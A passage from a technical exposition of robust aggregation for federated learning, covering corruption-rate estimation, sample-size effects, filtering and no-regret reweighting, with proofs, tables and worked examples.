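The average variance per coordinate matches the clean variance only if the clean vectors vary equally in every direction. Otherwise the average is lower than the top eigenvalue, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

### The corruption rate

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse a server that prepares for f̂ malicious clients out of n when the true number is f. They rate an aggregator by a number κ such that, whichever clients are malicious,

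‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean).

If the server underestimates f, there may be no finite κ. For example, with n = 100 and f̂ = 10, the trimmed mean discards ten values at each end. If eleven clients, one more than expected, send a huge value L, one of these values remains and moves the average of the remaining 80 by about L/80, so the error grows without limit as L increases.

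Overestimating f does less harm than underestimating it, but κ is then at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). The argument is similar to the one for the √ε floor. Suppose n − f̂ vectors are at 0 and f̂ are at L. If all the vectors at L are malicious, the honest vectors are identical and the server has to return 0. But the vectors at L could instead be honest, with f malicious vectors among those at 0. Then a fraction p = f̂/(n − f) of the honest vectors are at L, so the honest mean is pL and the honest variance is p(1 − p)L². The server receives the same vectors, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is p²L². Dividing by the variance gives p/(1 − p), which equals f̂/(n − f − f̂).

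With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, this lower limit is 0.125 if the server prepares for 10, 0.29 if it prepares for 20 and 0.8 if it prepares for 40. Chen and colleagues also construct an aggregator that comes within a factor of 84 of the limit, and show that the error of the trained model grows in the same proportion.

The reweighting loop partly avoids this problem because it also uses σ². If the variance of the vectors at 0 and L is below the threshold, the loop returns the plain mean, whatever ε the server assumes. A higher ε loosens the weight cap and allows more rounds, which does little harm if the threshold stays the same. Anderson and Phillips found that the best methods depended little on the assumed rate as long as it was at least the true rate. The trimmed mean got significantly worse as the assumed rate rose, because that rate determines how much it discards.

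Overestimating ε lets more bias through if the server calculates k from ε. With the formula of Zhu and colleagues, assuming a rate of 0.3 when the true rate is 0.1 raises k from 2.8 to 8.75, and the bias that can pass the check rises from 0.46σ to 0.93σ.

Underestimating ε is dangerous for the loop too, but the server can often detect it. Suppose 20 of 100 vectors are corrupted and the server has assumed five. The weight cap is then 1/95, so the 80 clean vectors can hold at most 84% of the weight and the corrupted vectors keep at least 16%. If the corrupted vectors are far enough from the clean ones, no weighting within the cap can pass the final check. A rule that ignores the cap and deletes one vector per round also fails the check, because it reaches its limit of 2εn = 10 rounds with at least ten corrupted vectors left. In both cases, the server can infer from the failure that its value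 for ε or σ² is too low.

The share of malicious clients also varies from round to round. If a server draws 100 clients at random from a large pool in which 10% are malicious, it gets more than ten malicious ones in about 42% of rounds. If it plans for ε = 0.2, the malicious share exceeds ε in fewer than one round in 1,000. But a cautious ε may be too large for a proof to apply. Lee and colleagues assume ε < 1/12 in their analysis, although their aggregator also worked in tests at 0.2.

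### Stability and the number of vectors

A guarantee that doesn't mention the dimension d still depends on it through the number of vectors. The link is stability, which Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia define for any variance and not just for a variance of 1. Let 0 < ε < 1/2 and δ ≥ ε. A set S of vectors is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to a centre μ and a variance σ² if every subset S′ with at least (1 − ε)|S| vectors satisfies both

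‖mean of S′ − μ‖ ≤ δσ

and

‖(1/|S′|) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ − σ²I‖ ≤ δ²σ²/ε,

where the sum runs over the vectors x in S′, I is the identity matrix, and the norm of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. With δ of order √ε, the right-hand side of the second condition is a constant times σ², so the condition just limits the top eigenvalue.

Small samples in high dimensions break that limit. Take 100 clean vectors from a distribution with variance σ² in each of 320,000 dimensions, about the size of the small image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues trained. Each vector has a length of about √320,000·σ, or 566σ, and any two of them are nearly perpendicular. Along the direction of one vector, that vector alone contributes 566²σ²/100 = 3,200σ² to the variance. The top eigenvalue of the sample is about

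(1 + √(d/n))²σ² ≈ 3,300σ²,

although the distribution has a variance of only σ² in every direction. For ε = 0.1, this sample can satisfy the second condition only if δ is at least 18, compared with the 0.3 or so that theory hopes for.

The server can instead define the clean variance as the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance of the clean vectors it has. Lee and colleagues state their bias bound in terms of this sample variance and assume (5ε, δ)-stability, with δ within a constant factor of the sample standard deviation (their δ is a distance, so it already includes σ). The mean part of this assumption then holds automatically, because with ε < 1/12, deleting a fraction 5ε of the vectors can't move their mean by more than 0.85 sample standard deviations. The bound is valid, but the unit it is measured in is now 58 times as large.

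The next table shows the effect for d = 320,000. Its last column gives the bias, in units of the distribution's σ, that corrupted vectors can cause if they all coincide, with ε = 0.1 and a threshold of nine times the sample's top eigenvalue.

| Number of vectors | Top eigenvalue of the clean sample | Bias that can pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,300σ² | 58σ |
| 1,000 | 360σ² | 19σ |
| 10,000 | 44σ² | 6.7σ |
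| 320,000 | 4σ² | 2.0σ |
| 32,000,000 | 1.2σ² | 1.1σ |

With 100 vectors, the strong aggregator still does better than a weak one, whose bound √(εd)·σ is 179σ. But when d is much larger than n, the strong aggregator reduces the factor of √d only to √(d/n), an improvement of order √n.

Part of this error would exist without any adversary. The mean of 100 clean vectors is itself about 57σ from the mean of their distribution, and for strongly convex losses Zhu and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the error of the trained model below the order of

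s · √((ε + d/n)/b),

where s² again limits the variance of single-sample gradients and b is the number of samples per client. With 100 clients, d/n is 3,200 and ε hardly matters. The two terms are equal only at d/ε clients, or 3.2 million for ε = 0.1. Sampling errors tend to cancel over many rounds of training, though, while an adversary can push in the same direction every time.

A threshold that doesn't account for the inflated eigenvalue is far too low. Anderson and Phillips tested this with Gaussian data of variance 1 in 500 dimensions, a tenth of it corrupted. The usual threshold for such data, 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), is 1.7, but with 500 vectors the clean data alone have a top eigenvalue of about 4. They therefore replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)², which is 6.0 when t is set to 10 to allow for random variation. They tried both thresholds with filtering and with quantum entropy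 scoring, a method that scores vectors along many directions at once.

| Method | Error with 500 vectors | Error with 200 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filtering, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filtering, adjusted threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, adjusted threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

With the usual threshold, both defences were several times worse than no defence. The adjusted threshold brought them close to the error expected from the clean vectors alone, which is about 1.05 for the larger sample and 1.67 for the smaller. No method beat the plain mean when the adversary only deleted extreme clean vectors. The simple form of the adjusted threshold assumes d ≤ 16n, so it doesn't cover 100 vectors in 320,000 dimensions. A longer version has no such limit and gives at most about 4,100σ²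 for that case.

The proofs for data with bounded variance need even more room. The threshold that Zhu and colleagues analyse for filtering includes a further factor,

1 + d·log(d/δ)/(nε),

where δ is now the probability that the guarantee fails. For d = 320,000, 100 clients, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, it is about 240,000. In their experiments, they cut the vectors into blocks of 1,000 coordinates to save computation, which brings the factor down to about 460, and they used the fixed constants instead. The 2017 tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues never met this problem, because they generated 10d/ε² vectors, or 400,000 for 400 dimensions.

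Because of this inflation, a server should also measure σ² on a clean sample the same size as the round. With 1,000 equally variable coordinates, the top eigenvalue is about 65σ² for a clean sample of 20 vectors and 17σ² for a sample of 100 from the same distribution, so a threshold based on the smaller sample is nearly four times too high for a round with 100 clients.

### Effective rank

Equal variance in all 320,000 directions is the worst case. The quantity that really matters is the effective rank, the total variance over all directions divided by the largest variance in any one:

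r = Tr(Σ)/σ²

Here Σ is the distribution's covariance matrix and Tr(Σ) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The effective rank r equals d if all directions vary equally and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A typical clean vector's squared distance from the mean is rσ², so it contributes about rσ²/n to the sample variance along its own direction. Anderson and Phillips give the expected squared error of a sample mean as Tr(Σ)/n, which also equals rσ²/n. Both expressions have r in place of d.

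If the variance along the j-th direction is σ²/j, then 320,000 dimensions have an effective rank of only 13, and 100 vectors are plenty. If the variance falls more slowly, as σ²/√j, the effective rank is about 1,130, and each of the 100 vectors adds about 11σ² to the variance along its own direction, which is still above a threshold of 9σ².

A low effective rank also helps weak aggregators, because the errors of coordinate-wise methods then add up to only about √(εr)·σ. Strong aggregators therefore have the largest advantage over weak ones when the effective rank is high and the number of vectors is even higher. Federated learning with 100 clients rarely meets both conditions.

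Real gradients may well have an effective rank far below d. A network's parameters act together, and samples of the same class tend to change many of them in similar ways, so much of the variation could lie along a limited number of shared directions. The closest evidence from Anderson and Phillips comes from embeddings, the vectors that language and image models use to represent their inputs. The adjusted methods could improve significantly on the plain mean for embeddings, but the results were less clear than for Gaussian data.

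A server can estimate the effective rank from clean updates by dividing their total variance by their top eigenvalue, but n vectors cannot give an estimate above n − 1. For the 100 equally variable vectors in 320,000 dimensions, the estimate is about 96. A value that close to the maximum means the true effective rank could be almost any larger number, and the server has too few vectors for a guarantee in units of the distribution's own σ.

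## Filtering: removing weight in proportion to the outlier score

Filtering is the simplest way to lower the weights in the reweighting loop, and Diakonikolas and Kane describe it as the method of choice in practice. It removes weight mainly from the vectors with the highest outlier scores. Once the server has found the top direction v, computing each score takes little more than one dot product.

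### Hard, soft and random removal

A hard filter deletes every vector beyond a cut-off distance from the mean. The running example has 45 clean vectors at −1, 45 at +1, five corrupted vectors at 10 and five at 20, with a mean of 1.5. A cut-off of 15 deletes the vectors at 20 and lowers the mean to 0.53. A cut-off of 5 deletes all ten corrupted vectors and gives the clean mean of 0. A cut-off of 2 also deletes the clean vectors at −1, and the mean of the rest is 1.

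If the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1, their thin tails suggest where to cut. The hard filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017 looks for a distance T such that the fraction of received vectors farther than T + s from the mean exceeds

8·exp(−T²/2) + a small correction.

The slack s allows for the shift that the corrupted vectors have already caused in the mean. The clean vectors that the filter flags can make up at most 2·exp(−T²/2) of all vectors, plus a smaller correction. At T = 4, that is 0.07%, while the filter deletes vectors only if it flags more than 0.27%. At least about three quarters of the vectors it deletes are therefore corrupted.

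The soft filter needs no cut-off. It multiplies each weight by

1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ,

where τᵢ is the vector's outlier score and τₘₐₓ is the highest score among the vectors that still have weight. The farthest vector loses all its weight and a vector at the mean loses none. Choudhary and colleagues give this form in their pseudocode. An implementation has to leave vectors with zero weight out of the maximum. Otherwise a vector it has already removed can keep τₘₐₓ high, and later rounds may bring no further weight to zero.

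A random filter deletes vector i with probability τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, the same ratio the soft filter uses, and leaves the surviving vectors with equal weights. On average, it therefore removes as much weight from each vector as the soft filter does.

### Two rounds on the running example

The first round of the soft filter removes all the weight from the vectors at 20 and about a fifth of the weight from those at 10.

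| Vectors | Score, round 1 | Original weight left | Score, round 2 | Original weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 clean at −1 | 6.25 | 98.2% | 2.05 | 96.0% |
| 45 clean at +1 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.32 | 99.6% |
| 5 corrupted at 10 | 72.25 | 78.9% | 91.5 | 0% |
| 5 corrupted at 20 | 342.25 | 0% | – | 0% |

After rescaling, the mean is 0.43 and the variance is 5.0. With a threshold of 9, the loop stops and returns 0.43, although the vectors at 10 still hold about 4% of the weight. With a threshold of √20, or about 4.5, the variance is still too high, so the filter runs again. The vectors at 10 now have the highest score and lose all their weight. The mean falls to 0.02 and the variance to 1.0, so the loop stops.

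The first round removes 6.1% of the total weight from the corrupted vectors and 0.9% from the clean ones. By the end of the second, the corrupted vectors have lost all of their 10% and the clean vectors have lost 2%. The remaining error of 0.02 arises because the clean vectors at −1 lost slightly more weight than those at +1, since the mean was positive in both rounds.

### Why corrupted vectors lose more weight than clean ones

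The soft filter removes weight from each group of vectors in proportion to the group's share of the total score Σᵢ wᵢτᵢ, which equals the variance λ along v. The proof must therefore show that the corrupted vectors account for more than half of this total whenever λ exceeds the threshold.

Let β be the fraction of the current weight on corrupted vectors. Let B be their part of the total score and G the clean vectors' part, so that B + G = λ. Suppose the weighted mean of the clean vectors lies a distance a from the overall mean along v. For the two groups to balance, the mean of the corrupted vectors must lie a(1 − β)/β away on the other side. This alone gives them a score of at least

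B ≥ β · (a(1 − β)/β)² = a²(1 − β)²/β.

The clean vectors' score comes from their spread and from the same offset a:

G = (1 − β)(V + a²),

where V is their weighted variance about their own mean. Using the first line to replace a² gives

G ≤ (1 − β)V + (β/(1 − β)) · B.

Now assume that, before rescaling, the clean vectors have so far lost no more weight than the corrupted ones. The corrupted vectors started with a fraction ε of the weight, so β is still at most ε. The filter has removed at most 2ε in total, and rescaling has multiplied the remaining weights by at most 1/(1 − 2ε). The clean vectors' spread contributed at most (1 − ε)σ² at the original weights, so it now contributes at most (1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε). Therefore

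G ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)) · σ² + (ε/(1 − ε)) · B.

If the clean vectors held at least half of the score, B would be no larger than G. Replacing B with G and solving would give G ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε))²σ², and λ would be at most twice that. So the corrupted vectors hold more than half of the score whenever

λ > 2 · ((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε))² · σ².

The right-hand side is 2.5σ² at a corruption rate of 10%, 3.6σ² at 20%, 6.1σ² at 30% and 18σ² at 40%. A threshold of 9σ² is therefore high enough for corruption rates up to about 34%, and √20·σ² for rates up to nearly 25%. The overlap bound gives a limit of only 15% for 9σ², because it doesn't account for how far out the corrupted vectors must lie to move the mean. The formula is 1 − ε times the constant that Zhu and colleagues use.

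The assumption holds at the start, when no vector has lost any weight. In each round that follows a failed check, the corrupted vectors lose more total weight than the clean ones, so the assumption still holds. The corrupted vectors start with a total weight of only ε, so the clean vectors lose less than ε over the whole run, and the total removed stays below 2ε. The overlap bound therefore applies to the returned mean.

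The published proof covers a much smaller range of corruption rates. At one step, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that 6√ε is at most 1/2, so the corruption rate is at most 1/144, or 0.7%. They aim to show that the corrupted vectors hold at least three quarters of the score at a threshold of 9. This requires a bound of 2.25 on the clean vectors' average score, but their printed bound, 2 + λ/5, is 3.8 at λ = 9. Assuming a still smaller ε repairs the step. They also start from random draws and must show that the clean sample is well behaved, whereas the argument above takes the sample's variance σ² as given.

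### The number of rounds

Each round of the soft filter reduces at least one more weight to zero, and the total removed is less than 2ε, so the loop ends within 2εn rounds. It can't continue after the corrupted vectors have lost all their weight, because the variance is then at most (1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε), which is below the threshold.

The running example needed two rounds out of a possible 20. An adversary can force more rounds by spreading its vectors out. Suppose 90 clean vectors form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and ten corrupted vectors lie on ten perpendicular axes at distances of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The top direction nearly coincides with the axis of the farthest vector. That vector loses all its weight in the first round, while the one at 900 loses about 0.3%. The filter removes one vector per round, so it needs ten rounds.

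Diakonikolas and Kane consider the soft filter somewhat slower in practice than random filters because it may need about εn rounds. A random filter often deletes several vectors at once, and on real datasets it typically finishes in a small constant number of rounds.

Proofs for hard filters use a different measure of progress. In one of the algorithms Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016, each step reduces the mismatch between the kept vectors and the clean set, as a fraction of the clean set, by at least 2ε/d. If the mismatch starts at 2ε, the filter takes at most d steps. That is a poor limit for a server with 100 clients and a million parameters, but such proofs assume far more vectors than dimensions.

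### Using the distance without squaring it

Some implementations reduce weights in proportion to the distance |v·(yᵢ − μ)| instead of its square, which breaks the proof. The weighted deviations from the mean sum to zero, so if all the corrupted vectors lie on one side of it, their total weighted distance equals the absolute value of the sum of the clean vectors' weighted deviations. This is at most the clean vectors' total weighted distance, so in this case the filter removes no more weight from the corrupted vectors than from the clean ones.

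In the running example, the two totals are equal because every clean vector lies below the mean of 1.5. Each group loses 7.3% of the total weight in the first round. The mean falls to 0.37, slightly better than the squared version's 0.43, but the clean vectors lose more than eight times as much weight as in that version.

At lower corruption rates, the clean vectors lose more weight relative to the corrupted ones. Suppose 1% of the vectors are at a single point far enough out to make the variance 9, and the clean vectors are split equally between −1 and +1. The unsquared rule then removes 3.5 times as much weight from the clean vectors as from the corrupted ones. With squared distances, the corrupted vectors would lose about 7.4 times as much as the clean ones. The unsquared rule may still give a good mean if it takes weight evenly from both sides of the clean data, but it doesn't guarantee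 that the clean vectors lose at most ε in total.

The random filter in the 2017 paper deletes each vector with probability τ/τₘₐₓ, even though it compares unsquared distances. It multiplies the largest distance by a random number Z between 0 and 1 and deletes every vector at or beyond the resulting cut-off. A vector at a fraction r of the largest distance is therefore deleted when Z is at most r. Because Z has density 2x, this happens with probability r², which equals τ/τₘₐₓ. If Z were drawn uniformly, the probability would be r, as in the unsquared rule.

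### Random removal

A fixed cut-off loses accuracy when the only thing known about the clean vectors is a bound on their variance. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to a fraction σ²/t² of them to lie farther than t from their mean. An adversary can place its own vectors to match this limit at every distance from 3σ to 1,000σ, so a filter that checks for too many vectors beyond some distance would detect little. Yet these vectors add about 2·ln(1,000/3)·σ², or 11.6σ², to the variance. The range of possible distances is wider in high dimensions, so the variance that can escape the filter grows with the logarithm of the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane report the same logarithmic loss for an early hard filter designed to learn linear separators from maliciously altered data.

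Choosing the cut-off at random avoids having to know which one is right. On average over the cut-offs, the filter deletes vectors in proportion to their squared distance, so the argument for the soft filter applies to the expected losses, though any single run may still go wrong.

We can bound the risk by counting the clean vectors that the filter has deleted plus the corrupted vectors it has kept, as a fraction of n. This fraction starts at ε and doesn't rise on average as long as the corrupted vectors account for at least half of the total score. A non-negative quantity with this property reaches three times its starting value with probability at most one third. (The standard name for it is a supermartingale, though Diakonikolas and Kane call it a sub-martingale.) So with probability at least 2/3, the clean vectors lose less than 3ε of the total weight, compared with ε for the soft filter.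 For a corruption rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 9σ², the bias bound then doubles to 2.8σ. Diakonikolas and Kane also count the clean vectors that the adversary replaced, so their count starts at 2ε and its limit is 6ε.

Their survey describes two ways to make the random choices. Randomised thresholding draws one number uniformly between 0 and τₘₐₓ and deletes every vector whose score is at least that high. Independent removal makes a separate random choice for each vector. On the running example, randomised thresholding has four possible outcomes in the first round:

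| Vectors deleted | Probability | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The five at 20 | 78.9% | 0.53 |
| All ten corrupted vectors | 19.3% | 0 |
| All ten, and the 45 clean vectors at −1 | 1.8% | 1 |
| All 100 | 0.07% | none |

Independent removal would delete the five vectors at 20 and, on average, one of those at 10 and one clean vector. Deleting all 45 vectors at −1 would be practically impossible. Diakonikolas and Kane give the failure probability of independent removal as exponentially small in εn, with an unspecified constant. They still see a possible advantage in randomised thresholding, because runs that do better than the theoretical guarantee balance its bad runs.

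A guarantee that holds with probability 2/3 is of little use for training, where the server aggregates thousands of times. Over 1,000 rounds, it would allow an average of 333 failures. But the server can detect these failures. A successful run deletes fewer than 3εn clean vectors and at most εn corrupted ones, so a run that deletes 4εn or more has failed, and the server can repeat it with new random numbers. The chance that five runs in a row fail is at most 1/243, or 0.4%. In the running example, the limit is 40 vectors, so this check would catch both bad outcomes, which delete 55 and 100.

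The 2017 paper states its theorem for bounded variance with a success probability of 9/10, but the proof in its appendix gives only 2/3. The chance of failure comes partly from the filter's random choices and partly from the draw of the clean sample. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* improves the analysis of the second source. It shows that, without any change to iterative filtering, the error grows with the required confidence almost as slowly as it would for Gaussian data.

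### The sharper guarantee for Gaussian-like data

If the clean vectors have Gaussian-like tails and the server knows their variance in every direction, filtering can reduce the bias from order √ε·σ to order ε√(log(1/ε))·σ.

To achieve this, the server first rescales the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. It then uses a threshold only slightly above 1, by an amount of order ε·log(1/ε). At such a low threshold, the ordinary score no longer singles out the corrupted vectors. For example, if 9,900 of 10,000 vectors are Gaussian and the other 100 sit at a point 7 units from their mean, the variance along the line to that point is 1.48, but the clean vectors contribute 0.99 of it. The soft filter described above would take twice as much weight from the clean vectors as from the corrupted ones.

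The hard filter solves this with its tail test. Diakonikolas and Kane's *universal filter* instead keeps only the εn highest scores and sets the rest to zero before it removes anything. In the example, the 100 highest scores almost certainly belong to the 100 corrupted vectors, because a Gaussian vector practically never lies that far out. In general, stability limits the sum of the highest clean scores, because removing any small fraction of the clean vectors hardly changes their variance. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the corrupted vectors account for at least half of the remaining score once the variance exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε, where δ is the stability radius. For Gaussian-like data with δ = ε√(log(1/ε)) and ε = 0.01, that threshold is about 1.37. The universal filter needs only stability, without the explicit tail bound on the clean sample that the hard filter requires.

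Both filters need an accurate value for the clean variance, not just an upper limit. If the server uses a variance of 1 along some direction when the true value is 0.5, corrupted vectors can add another 0.5 without triggering the check. If they make up 1% of the data, they can then shift the mean by about 0.07. If the true variance is 2, clean data fails the check. The sharper guarantee also requires more vectors, on the order of d/ε² instead of (d/ε)·log d.

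The server could try to estimate the covariance matrix from the corrupted data. The 2017 paper does this for Gaussian data with a filter based on fourth moments, which detects outliers in the variance much as ordinary filtering detects them in the mean. This filter needs on the order of d²/ε² vectors, or about ten trillion for 320,000 parameters and a corruption rate of 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

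In training, even well-behaved gradients therefore tend to get only the weaker guarantee. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that gradients have Gaussian-like tails but not that the server knows their covariance. With N samples on each of m machines, of which a fraction ε are malicious, they bound the size of the true gradient at the end of training. Constants and logarithmic factors are omitted here:

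| Aggregator | Error caused by malicious machines | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d/√N | d/√(Nm) + √d/N |
| Trimmed mean | εd/√N | d/√(Nm) |
| Filtering | √ε/√N | √d/√(Nm) |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | ε/√N | √d/√(Nm) |

Filtering matches the lower limit on sampling error but has √ε where the limit has ε. In the first column, the median has a smaller bound than filtering when the dimension d is below 1/ε, which is ten at a corruption rate of 10%. Yin and colleagues' result covers non-convex losses, unlike Su and Xu's analysis of filtering-style aggregation, and doesn't require the number of data points to grow with the square of the dimension, but it makes a stronger assumption about tails.

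An error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) is probably hard to improve on by much. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through estimated averages, need more than polynomial time to do any better when the adversary can replace vectors. If the adversary can only add vectors, a more elaborate filter achieves an error of order ε, which is optimal.

### The 2017 experiments

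Diakonikolas and colleagues tested filtering on synthetic data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% of the vectors corrupted. The clean vectors were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. In the reported test, the corrupted vectors came from a mixture of two distributions with binary coordinates, one of which had a few large coordinates. They used 1,000 vectors per dimension, so the sampling error of the clean mean was only about 0.03. They ran the experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

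They measured how much farther each estimate was from the true mean than the average of the clean vectors was. This excess grew with the dimension for the plain mean, the geometric median, a simple pruning of far-off points and an estimator based on random subsamples. It stayed much smaller for filtering and for the algorithm of Lai and colleagues, and was smallest for filtering, whose error was almost the same as that of the clean average.

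An excess near zero is better than the worst-case guarantee, since ε√(log(1/ε)) is about 0.15 at this corruption rate, probably because the noise was easy to recognise. The pattern held across several noise distributions, but the researchers don't report an attack designed to stay just below the filter's threshold. The experiment therefore confirms that filtering removes obvious outliers without much damage to clean data, and that its advantage over the simple methods grows with the dimension. It provides little evidence about the largest bias an informed adversary could cause.

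They also tested the covariance filter in 10 to 100 dimensions with a corruption rate of 0.05. Memory limited the size of these tests because the method works with fourth moments. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was on the order of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai and colleagues' covariance estimator.

The test on European genetic data used a 20-dimensional version of the dataset. Without added noise, plotting the individuals along the two directions of greatest variance produces something that resembles a map of Europe. With noise added, the naive methods lost this pattern, but filtering largely recovered it. Lai and colleagues' method also gave a recognisable but more skewed map. The researchers judged the maps by eye because the data have no known true covariance to compare with.

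One of their practical changes was to measure the filter's distances from the median along the top direction instead of from the weighted mean, which gave better results. The weighted mean is good enough for the proof, but the corrupted vectors have already moved it. In the running example, the median is 1. Measuring from it raises the corrupted vectors' share of the total score from 88% to 92%, and one round of the soft filter brings the mean to 0.42 instead of 0.43. The gain is small here because the corrupted vectors have also moved the median, from the middle of the clean vectors to the upper of the two clean groups.

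## No-regret reweighting: small steps under a weight cap

Apart from rescaling all weights by the same factor, filtering only removes weight. A clean vector that loses weight in an early round, while the corrupted vectors still distort the mean, doesn't get it back. The no-regret rule takes smaller steps and restores the weight cap after each one, which lets clean vectors regain lost weight.

In their proof for this rule, Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020, *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*) treat the loop as a repeated game and apply a standard theorem from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose losses become known only afterwards. Earlier proofs for filtering needed a specially designed measure of progress.

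### The game

The server plays both sides of a two-player game. In each round, the weights player chooses weights under the cap, then the direction player sees them and chooses a direction. The weights player's loss is the weighted variance along that direction, Σᵢ wᵢτᵢ. The direction player always picks the top direction, which maximizes this loss and makes it equal to the top eigenvalue λ.

The weights player doesn't know which vectors are clean, but we can compare its payments with those of someone who does. Let p be the weighting that gives equal weight to the untouched clean vectors and none to the corrupted ones. The cap allows p. In any given round, p would have paid Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ, the average score of the clean vectors. The *regret* is the extra amount that the weights player has paid over all rounds:

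regret = Σₜ (λₜ − Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ)

Here λₜ is the top eigenvalue in round t, and the scores are from the same round. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the server's weights do nearly as well as p in at least one round.

### The update and the projection

After each round, the server multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on the score:

wᵢ ← wᵢ(1 − ητᵢ), with η = 1/(2ρ)

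ρ is an upper bound on the scores, so no vector loses more than half its weight in one round. The soft filter uses the same formula with η = 1/τₘₐₓ, which reduces the farthest vector's weight to zero.

The server then replaces the new weights with the closest weighting that respects the cap. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one weighting w is from another weighting p:

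D(p‖w) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/wᵢ)

To compute this projection, the server multiplies all the weights by a common factor c and lowers any that exceed the cap to the cap, choosing c so that the resulting weights sum to one.

Suppose four vectors have weights of 0.25, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.06 after an update, and the cap is 1/3. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would give 0.36, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.09, and the first two would exceed the cap. The projection instead sets those two to 1/3 and divides the remaining third between the other two in proportion to their weights, which raises them to 0.24 and 0.10.

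### The running example

The highest score in the running example is 342.25, for the five corrupted vectors at 20. If the server uses that score as the ceiling, the first update leaves the vectors at 20 with half their weight, those at 10 with 89%, and the clean vectors with at least 99%. After rescaling, the heaviest vector holds about 1/97 of the total weight, which is below the cap of 1/90, so the server doesn't need to clip any weights.

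The mean falls from 1.5 to 0.99 and the variance from 23.65 to 14.9. One round of the soft filter lowered them to 0.43 and 5.0. The next table continues the run, with the ceiling reset each round to the highest score.

| Rounds completed | Mean | Variance | Weight on the vectors at 10 | Weight on the vectors at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 23.65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 14.9 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
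| 2 | 0.69 | 10.0 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 7.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 4.50 | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 3.9 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 9, the loop stops after three rounds and returns 0.52. With a threshold of √20 (about 4.47), it stops after six rounds and returns 0.29. Filtering took one round to return 0.43 at the first threshold and two rounds to return 0.02 at the second.

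If the server keeps going, the vectors at +1 are at the cap from the eleventh round, and the projection returns weight to the vectors at −1, which had lost more in the early rounds. The mean is 0.05 after 20 rounds and then tends to zero, because 90 clean vectors under a cap of 1/90 can hold all the weight only if their weights are equal. The filter stopped at a mean of 0.02 because it has no step that evens out the clean weights.

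The version by Hopkins and colleagues has no stopping threshold. It runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns the weighted mean from the round with the smallest top eigenvalue.

### The regret bound

The proof tracks D(p‖w), the divergence between the clean weighting p and the server's current weights. The update multiplies each wᵢ by 1 − ητᵢ, and the rescaling divides every weight by the new total, which is 1 − ηλ. Together they change the divergence by

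log(1 − ηλ) − Σᵢ pᵢ log(1 − ητᵢ).

The first term is at most −ηλ. Since ητᵢ is at most 1/2, −log(1 − ητᵢ) is at most 1.5ητᵢ. The divergence therefore falls by at least

η(λ − 1.5·Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ).

Clipping can't undo this because it projects the weights onto a convex set, which never moves them farther from any member of that set. The set includes p because p respects the cap.

The divergence starts at some value D₁ and can't become negative, so its total fall over all rounds is at most D₁. Dividing by η gives the regret bound:

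Σₜ (λₜ − 1.5·Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ) ≤ 2ρD₁

The factor 1.5 approaches 1 as the steps shrink, but smaller steps require more rounds. The rule is called no-regret because, with small enough steps, its average regret per round tends to zero.

To turn this into a guarantee, we need to know how much p can pay. The projection keeps the weights under the cap, so the overlap bound limits the average clean score, as before:

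Σᵢ pᵢτᵢ ≤ σ² + (ε/(1 − 2ε))·(σ + √λ)²

For ε = 0.1 and λ = 9σ², the right-hand side is 3σ². A round that fails a threshold of 9σ² therefore contributes at least 9σ² − 1.5·3σ² = 4.5σ² to the left-hand side of the regret bound, and the contribution grows with λ. Because the total can't exceed 2ρD₁, the number of failed rounds is at most

2ρD₁/(4.5σ²).

The weighting that finally passes the check is under the cap, so the earlier limit of 1.41σ on the bias applies.

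### Why about d rounds are enough

The starting divergence D₁ is small because equal weights are already close to p. Each untouched clean vector has weight 1/n at the start and 1/((1 − ε)n) in p, so

D₁ = log(1/(1 − ε)),

which is 0.105 for ε = 0.1 and close to ε in general. In the running example, no score can exceed 441, the square of the distance from −1 to 20, so at most 20 rounds can fail a threshold of 9. Three did.

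The ceiling ρ is the harder part, because an adversary can make scores as large as it likes. Suppose one of the five vectors at 20 is at 10,000 instead. It loses half its weight every round but never reaches zero, so it still determines ρ. A vector at 20 then loses only about two millionths of its weight per round.

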